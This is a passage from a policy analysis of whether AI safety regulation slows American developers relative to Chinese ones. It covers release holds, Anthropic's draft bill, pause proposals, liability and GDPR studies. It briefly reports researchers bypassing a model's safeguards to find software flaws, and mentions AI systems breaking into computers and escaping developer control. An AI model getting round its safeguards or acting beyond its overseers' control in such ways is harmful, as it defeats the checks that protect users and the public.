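Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who wrote for a body that advocates certification, offer another explanation. Buyers can't tell a carefully tested system from one with good marketing, so they discount every company's claims, and careful companies can't charge more. They cite a survey of 56 venture capital investors in which 73 percent expected companies with better AI safety practices to do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

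If that is the problem, the yearly audits Illinois will require from 2028 could help, because buyers would see an outsider's findings for the first time. But a hospital would want to know whether the model is safe, and an audit of legal compliance may not show that.

### Did bans on DeepSeek help American developers?

Government bans can make customers switch products whatever they prefer. New York, Italy and South Korea restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, but they did so over privacy, surveillance or censorship, not because it lacked a safety framework. Their restrictions are therefore not evidence that compute-triggered rules attract buyers.

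There appear to be no public figures on where DeepSeek's users in those places went. State employees who lost access may have switched to ChatGPT, but the bans covered a small part of the market. In mid-July 2026, 17 months after New York acted, Gordon still counted DeepSeek among the developers of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter.

Companies can also address the privacy problem without giving up Chinese models. When Congress began investigating Airbnb's use of them, the company replied that it used only a limited number, all open-source, and ran them through approved providers based in the United States. In such cases, the business goes to the American company that runs the servers rather than to American model developers.

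### Has anyone bought a model because it complied?

No buyer is publicly known to have chosen a model because its developer complied with SB 53 or signed the EU's code of practice. Such a choice could easily stay private, since companies rarely publish the questionnaires they send to suppliers. A large bank, for example, might well ask for a safety framework and reject a developer that had none.

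SB 53 can't help a customer choose among the leading American developers, because it probably covers all of them. The European code is a better way to tell companies apart, because Meta and the major Chinese developers have not signed it. If buyers care about the code, signatories should gain European customers from companies that haven't signed, though differences in price and quality would make the effect hard to isolate. Siemens, a European company, chose to work with Alibaba even though Alibaba had not signed.

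European law could influence purchases more directly if companies dropped developers that failed to supply the required documentation. That would give developers that comply an advantage, but the advantage depends on the Commission enforcing the law.

### Selling American AI abroad

The Trump administration is trying to win foreign customers through an export program that the president created in July 2025 to offer allied countries packages of chips, models and software. The program had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times what officials expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026)).

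The US AI exports program provides little evidence yet on whether safety rules help sell AI. Companies could start applying for support on specific foreign deals only on 30 November, according to Cailian Press's *美国启动AI出口计划* (2026). The program's benefits are mainly financial and diplomatic. ifeng's *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026) lists faster export licenses, priority access to federal credit and help from American officials overseas, but no safety certificate. Even if sales rise, the program may not be the cause. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that it could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway.

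Foreign buyers also need to trust that they will keep their access. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after disagreeing with Anthropic about whether the model was safe to deploy, and Anthropic withdrew it. The restriction was brief, but George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Gordon that it "really backfired" by making countries such as Singapore and India less sure of American policy. Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that no government could take it away.

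### Preventing a harsher reaction

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that modest rules now could prevent severe ones later. Governments overreact after disasters, he writes, and even a small AI-assisted attack could affect the AI industry the way the 11 September 2001 attacks affected aviation. He thinks a 1 percent rise in training costs would probably be worth it if it halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe.

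A rough calculation shows how little the rules would have to achieve:

necessary reduction in risk = delay the rule causes ÷ delay it might prevent

A 1 percent compliance cost delays a developer by about 2.4 days. If a harsh reaction would delay American developers by six months, or about 180 days, the rule makes up for its own delay by making that reaction 1.3 percentage points less likely. Halving the risk would be enough if it started at about 2.7 percent.

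But nobody has shown that SB 53 reduces the risk by even that much. The Fable 5 dispute is discouraging, because SB 53 had been in force for five months and did not prevent a sudden federal restriction. Supporters could fairly reply that a state disclosure law was never meant to settle such disputes, and that a federal procedure might have settled this one.

### Keeping model weights from thieves

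Alexander also argues that safety rules protect the American lead by making developers guard their models. If a Chinese company stole the weights of the best American model, it could match that model immediately, without the chips or months needed to train it. The American lead would disappear until American developers released something better.

By the same calculation, a rule could easily protect more of the American lead than it loses through delay. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch's index. If a theft would close a gap of that size, a rule that delayed American developers by 2.4 days would make up for the delay if it cut the chance of theft by 1.6 percentage points over the period in which the stolen model stayed competitive.

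Developers already have a strong reason to protect their model weights, since a company loses sales if its model is stolen. But the country also loses part of its technological lead, and because the company doesn't bear that loss, it may spend less on security than the national interest requires. That is a good argument for a legal security standard.

SB 53 does not set a minimum security standard, since a company with weak security can comply by describing it accurately. The EU's requirement of adequate cybersecurity is stricter on paper. Neither law would stop distillation, which doesn't require access to a model's weights.

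## Which AI rules could change the race?

A rule could change the AI race if it delayed the leading American developers for months or kept American businesses from using AI, while leaving their Chinese competitors unaffected. None of the four compute-triggered laws in Europe and the United States comes close to doing this. Four more burdensome kinds of rule might, and the claim that regulation helps China is strongest when applied to them.

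The best Chinese models are roughly four to seven months behind the best American ones, so a rule that delayed American developers by one month would shorten their lead by between a seventh and a quarter.

| Kind of rule | How it could slow American AI | Who bears it | Likely size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to hold back a release | Customers wait, and so do researchers if the hold covers internal use | A few leading developers | Two to three weeks per hold in 2026, and longer under some proposals |
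| Limit on the pace of development | Smaller training runs, or less use of new models in research | A few leading developers | Potentially more than six months lost per year |
| Rules on the application layer | Slower adoption | Many businesses and public bodies | Unmeasured, but possibly as large as the lead |
| Broad liability | Companies withhold products or never start | Anyone whose product might cause harm | Small in most years, very large after a disaster |

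### Holding back a release

The US government held back two companies' frontier models in 2026, under a president who opposed state regulation of AI. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier policy of avoiding guardrails in order to beat China.

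President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks rather than on training compute. The order also says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

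A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power, an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for general use. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

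The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If so, the directive took away a leading American product over an ability that a Chinese competitor already offered. In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official instead blames the way Anthropic responded to the government's concerns.

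In late June the administration next asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The general release followed on 9 July, according to the schedule in Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

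| Federal measure in 2026 | What triggered it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified test of cyber abilities | Up to 30 days of early access, voluntary |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A directive naming the two models | 19 days until Fable returned on 1 July; 14 days until some American organizations could use Mythos |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | A request to one company | About two weeks |

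Each of these holds lasted several times longer than the 2.4-day delay that a 1 percent compliance cost would cause a developer. Assuming that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a 19-day hold would have done as much harm as an 8 percent rise in the price of computing power if it had stopped all research. Under the same assumptions, a 30-day hold would equal a 13 percent rise, and a 90-day hold would equal a 45 percent rise.

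Most of the harm was probably to sales rather than research, though the Fable directive also kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best model. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much research Anthropic lost.

A rule requiring 30 days of government access could also delay a release by much less than 30 days. It may barely delay the release if officials test the model while the developer runs its own tests, but if they start only when the developer has finished, every release comes a month late. A 90-day wait would use up most of a four-month lead.

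Uncertainty adds to the burden, because a start-up hoping to reach the frontier can't plan a release around rules it hasn't seen. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

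On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the president. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, its main elements are independent audits and stronger internal controls. The commitment left the companies to regulate themselves, so it did not settle when the government may stop a release.

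### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had said on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify a recall. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

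Politico published Anthropic's own draft AI bill on 16 October. The draft combines a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a $500 million revenue test and would let a court halt a model for 45 days, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*.

The conditions for suspending a model are narrow. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model.

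Outside evaluators would register with the department, check the developers and their models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates reacted angrily and preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise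 enough".

The advocates' complaint should reassure anyone worried about competition with China. Under the draft, the government could hardly have withdrawn Fable 5 over the Amazon report, which found a few minor flaws, not an imminent catastrophe. Such a compute-triggered federal law might therefore expose American developers to fewer sudden delays than they faced in June, when no such law existed.

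The rule would still treat Chinese developers more lightly. Moonshot probably used more than 10^25 FLOP to train Kimi K3, but if a developer has to meet both the compute and revenue tests, its revenue would probably be too low for the rule to apply.

Other proposals could cause longer delays. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. How much that would slow developers depends on who has the burden of proof. Most releases would go ahead on time if the government had to show that a model is dangerous. But if developers had to show that a model is safe, every release would be delayed until they did, and researchers don't yet know how to prove that.

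### Limits on the pace of development

A limit on development would do more harm than a hold on releases, because it slows the research itself and the loss grows every year. Suppose a law let American developers only double their training compute each year, while Chinese compute went on growing 4.5-fold. American developers would lose the equivalent of 6.5 months of growth in the first year and the same again in the second. A tenfold compute advantage would shrink as follows:

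advantage after n years = 10 × (2 ÷ 4.5)^n

The lead would be 4.4-fold after one year, 2-fold after two and gone before the end of the third. The example probably exaggerates the effect on capability, since better algorithms have lately contributed more to progress than compute has. It also assumes that China could get enough chips to keep up that growth.

No one has proposed exactly this rule, but several proposals from 2026 would limit AI development in other ways. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) describes calls to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process used to build better ones. Lorica doubts that anyone could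 enforce such a pause without a clearer definition. For example, a pause might or might not cover a coding agent that speeds up a training program.

Lorica also discusses a proposal to require developers to offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in their own research. With a capability gap of four to seven months, a three-month delay could erase much of the American lead, and a nine-month delay could erase all of it. The actual loss would be smaller because researchers could keep using older models during the delay. But China's rules exempt internal research, so Chinese laboratories could use their newest models immediately. Lorica is skeptical for a different reason: public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools.

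Some developers want to slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing the frontier, but his company has not turned it into a bill. Its head of federal affairs, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy.

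David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily if they wished, but he rejected an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate, saying they would "form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). His answer doesn't solve the companies' problem, because one that slows down alone loses customers to the other and to Chinese companies.

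How much a pause hurt American competitiveness would depend on what China did during it. Chinese developers make part of their progress by copying American methods and training on American models' outputs, so they would probably slow down too. But they could still finish copying what already exists, and by the end of a long pause most of the gap could be gone.

Most advocates of a pause want a mutual one. Astral Codex Ten notes that the campaign group PauseAI asks for an international treaty that China would also sign. If both countries kept to it, the gap between them would stay about the same, but it would be difficult to check that they did. Tags that report a chip's location could help. They would also make it easier to catch smugglers, so the United States could gain from them even without a treaty. Without some way to check compliance, a pause would put a bigger burden on whichever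 country obeyed it.

### Rules on the application layer

The application layer is the use of AI by businesses and public bodies, as distinct from the building of models. Scott Alexander thinks this is where China has its best chance. In his account, China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind and plans to put them into factories, robots and weapons faster than America does. A simple sum shows why that could work:

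American lead in use = capability gap + China's adoption delay − America's adoption delay

If American models are seven months ahead but American hospitals take ten months longer than Chinese hospitals to adopt new models, Chinese hospitals use AI that is three months more advanced.

Alexander's example of a rule that could cause such a delay is Colorado's 2024 AI Act. It required institutions that used AI in important decisions, such as hiring or medical care, to assess every year whether the system discriminated. They also had to tell the people affected and let them appeal. A large bank could give this work to its compliance department. A clinic with twelve employees might decide the software wasn't worth the trouble, which wouldn't show up in a study of training costs.

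Colorado legislators postponed that version in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the yearly assessments but keeps notices and lets people request human review. It is less demanding for small users but still covers far more organizations than SB 53 does.

China's filing rules cover chatbots offered to the public but not a factory's own use of a model. If a U.S. state required yearly assessments of every such use, factories there would face a requirement that those rules don't impose on Chinese factories.

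Nobody appears to have measured how many months an American application-layer law has delayed adoption. Businesses also adopt AI slowly for many other reasons, including old software and staff who don't trust AI. Still, someone worried about China has more reason to examine application-layer laws than any other kind of AI rule, and repealing every compute threshold would leave those laws unchanged.

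### Liability and the lesson of the GDPR

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. Sacks prefers it to an approval process. Constantin reports that the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, so an injured person won't have to prove the maker was careless.

Liability costs a leading developer little in most years. Suppose there were a 1 percent chance each year that a court would order a company to pay $24 billion. The expected cost would be $240 million a year, or 1 percent of a $24 billion research budget, which is equivalent to a delay of about 2.4 days. But a company that might not survive the judgment would be more cautious than that average implies. It could hold back a model for months, so SB 1047's opponents were reasonable to worry about this.

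Insurance would spread the risk if insurers could price it, but Lorica points out that they have little historical data. He adds that courts would have to separate a model's faults from the mistakes of the company using it. Until they had done so in a few cases, a start-up building medical software on someone else's model would not know how much of the risk it bore.

The best-studied precedent for a broad and costly technology law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It covers nearly every organization that handles the personal data of people in the EU and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Economists have measured its effects on investment, apps and competition.

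*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Weekly deals in the EU fell 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank 39.6 percent. The study covers only the first few months, and 2018 was an exceptionally good year for American venture capital, which may account for some of the difference.

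Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. This estimate depends far more on the model's assumptions than the app counts do.

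*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supply them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained market share. Overall, the drop in supplier use and the rise in concentration had faded by the end of 2018, but the law's effect lasted in advertising.

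The three studies support opponents' general point that a technology law can do serious economic damage and move investment between continents, but they offer little evidence about a law that covers five companies. The damage from the GDPR came mostly through small firms that closed, never started or lost customers to larger ones. SB 53 places its heavier duties on the largest developers and spares the small ones, so any effect on market concentration should be a slight reduction.

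The GDPR is a much better guide to what might happen under strict liability for every AI product, or under a law like Colorado's original act. It would also be relevant if a compute threshold fell so far behind the technology that hundreds of small developers exceeded it.

### Do light rules lead to heavy ones?

An opponent can accept that SB 53 delays AI developers by only a few days and still object that it makes a later rule that delays them by months more likely. This objection deserves more attention than its critics usually give it, because even a small increase in that likelihood matters. By the same arithmetic that supports early, modest rules, SB 53 would do twice as much harm if it made a six-month delay 1.3 percentage points more likely.

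Several measures tighten the rules. Illinois added the yearly audits that California's legislators had removed from SB 53. In June 2026 a federal bill called the Great American AI Act proposed audits twice a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill may be the best example for opponents. SB 53 uses California's definition of a catastrophe to decide what companies must report, and the draft bill uses the same definition to decide when a court may block a model.

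Rules have also become lighter. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists as defunct. New York cut its maximum fines before its law took effect, and Colorado replaced its AI Act. The Great American AI Act would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists similar federal efforts, including recommendations to Congress in March for a single national approach.

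Examples alone can't show whether disclosure laws lead to more restrictive ones, but the timing of the 2026 restrictions suggests that cybersecurity concerns matter more. The federal government acted against Fable 5 because of a report about cyberattacks, and it used export control powers unrelated to California's SB 53. It would have had the same report and the same powers if California had never passed the law. Congress, too, began considering a power to block models after AI systems had broken into other companies' computers.

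The risk that a rule becomes stricter over time also depends on how the law can be changed. California's legislature has to vote to lower the threshold or add a duty, which gives opponents a chance to defeat each change, as they defeated SB 1047. The European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, so the objection is stronger in Europe. A legislature concerned about this could require a new vote for any added duty, or give the law an expiry date, and still collect safety reports.

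The same delay could also matter more later. Alexander thinks China may solve its chip shortage in the 2030s, perhaps just as support grows for safety rules strict enough to slow American developers substantially. A three-month delay that leaves the United States ahead today could put it behind if its lead had shrunk to two months.
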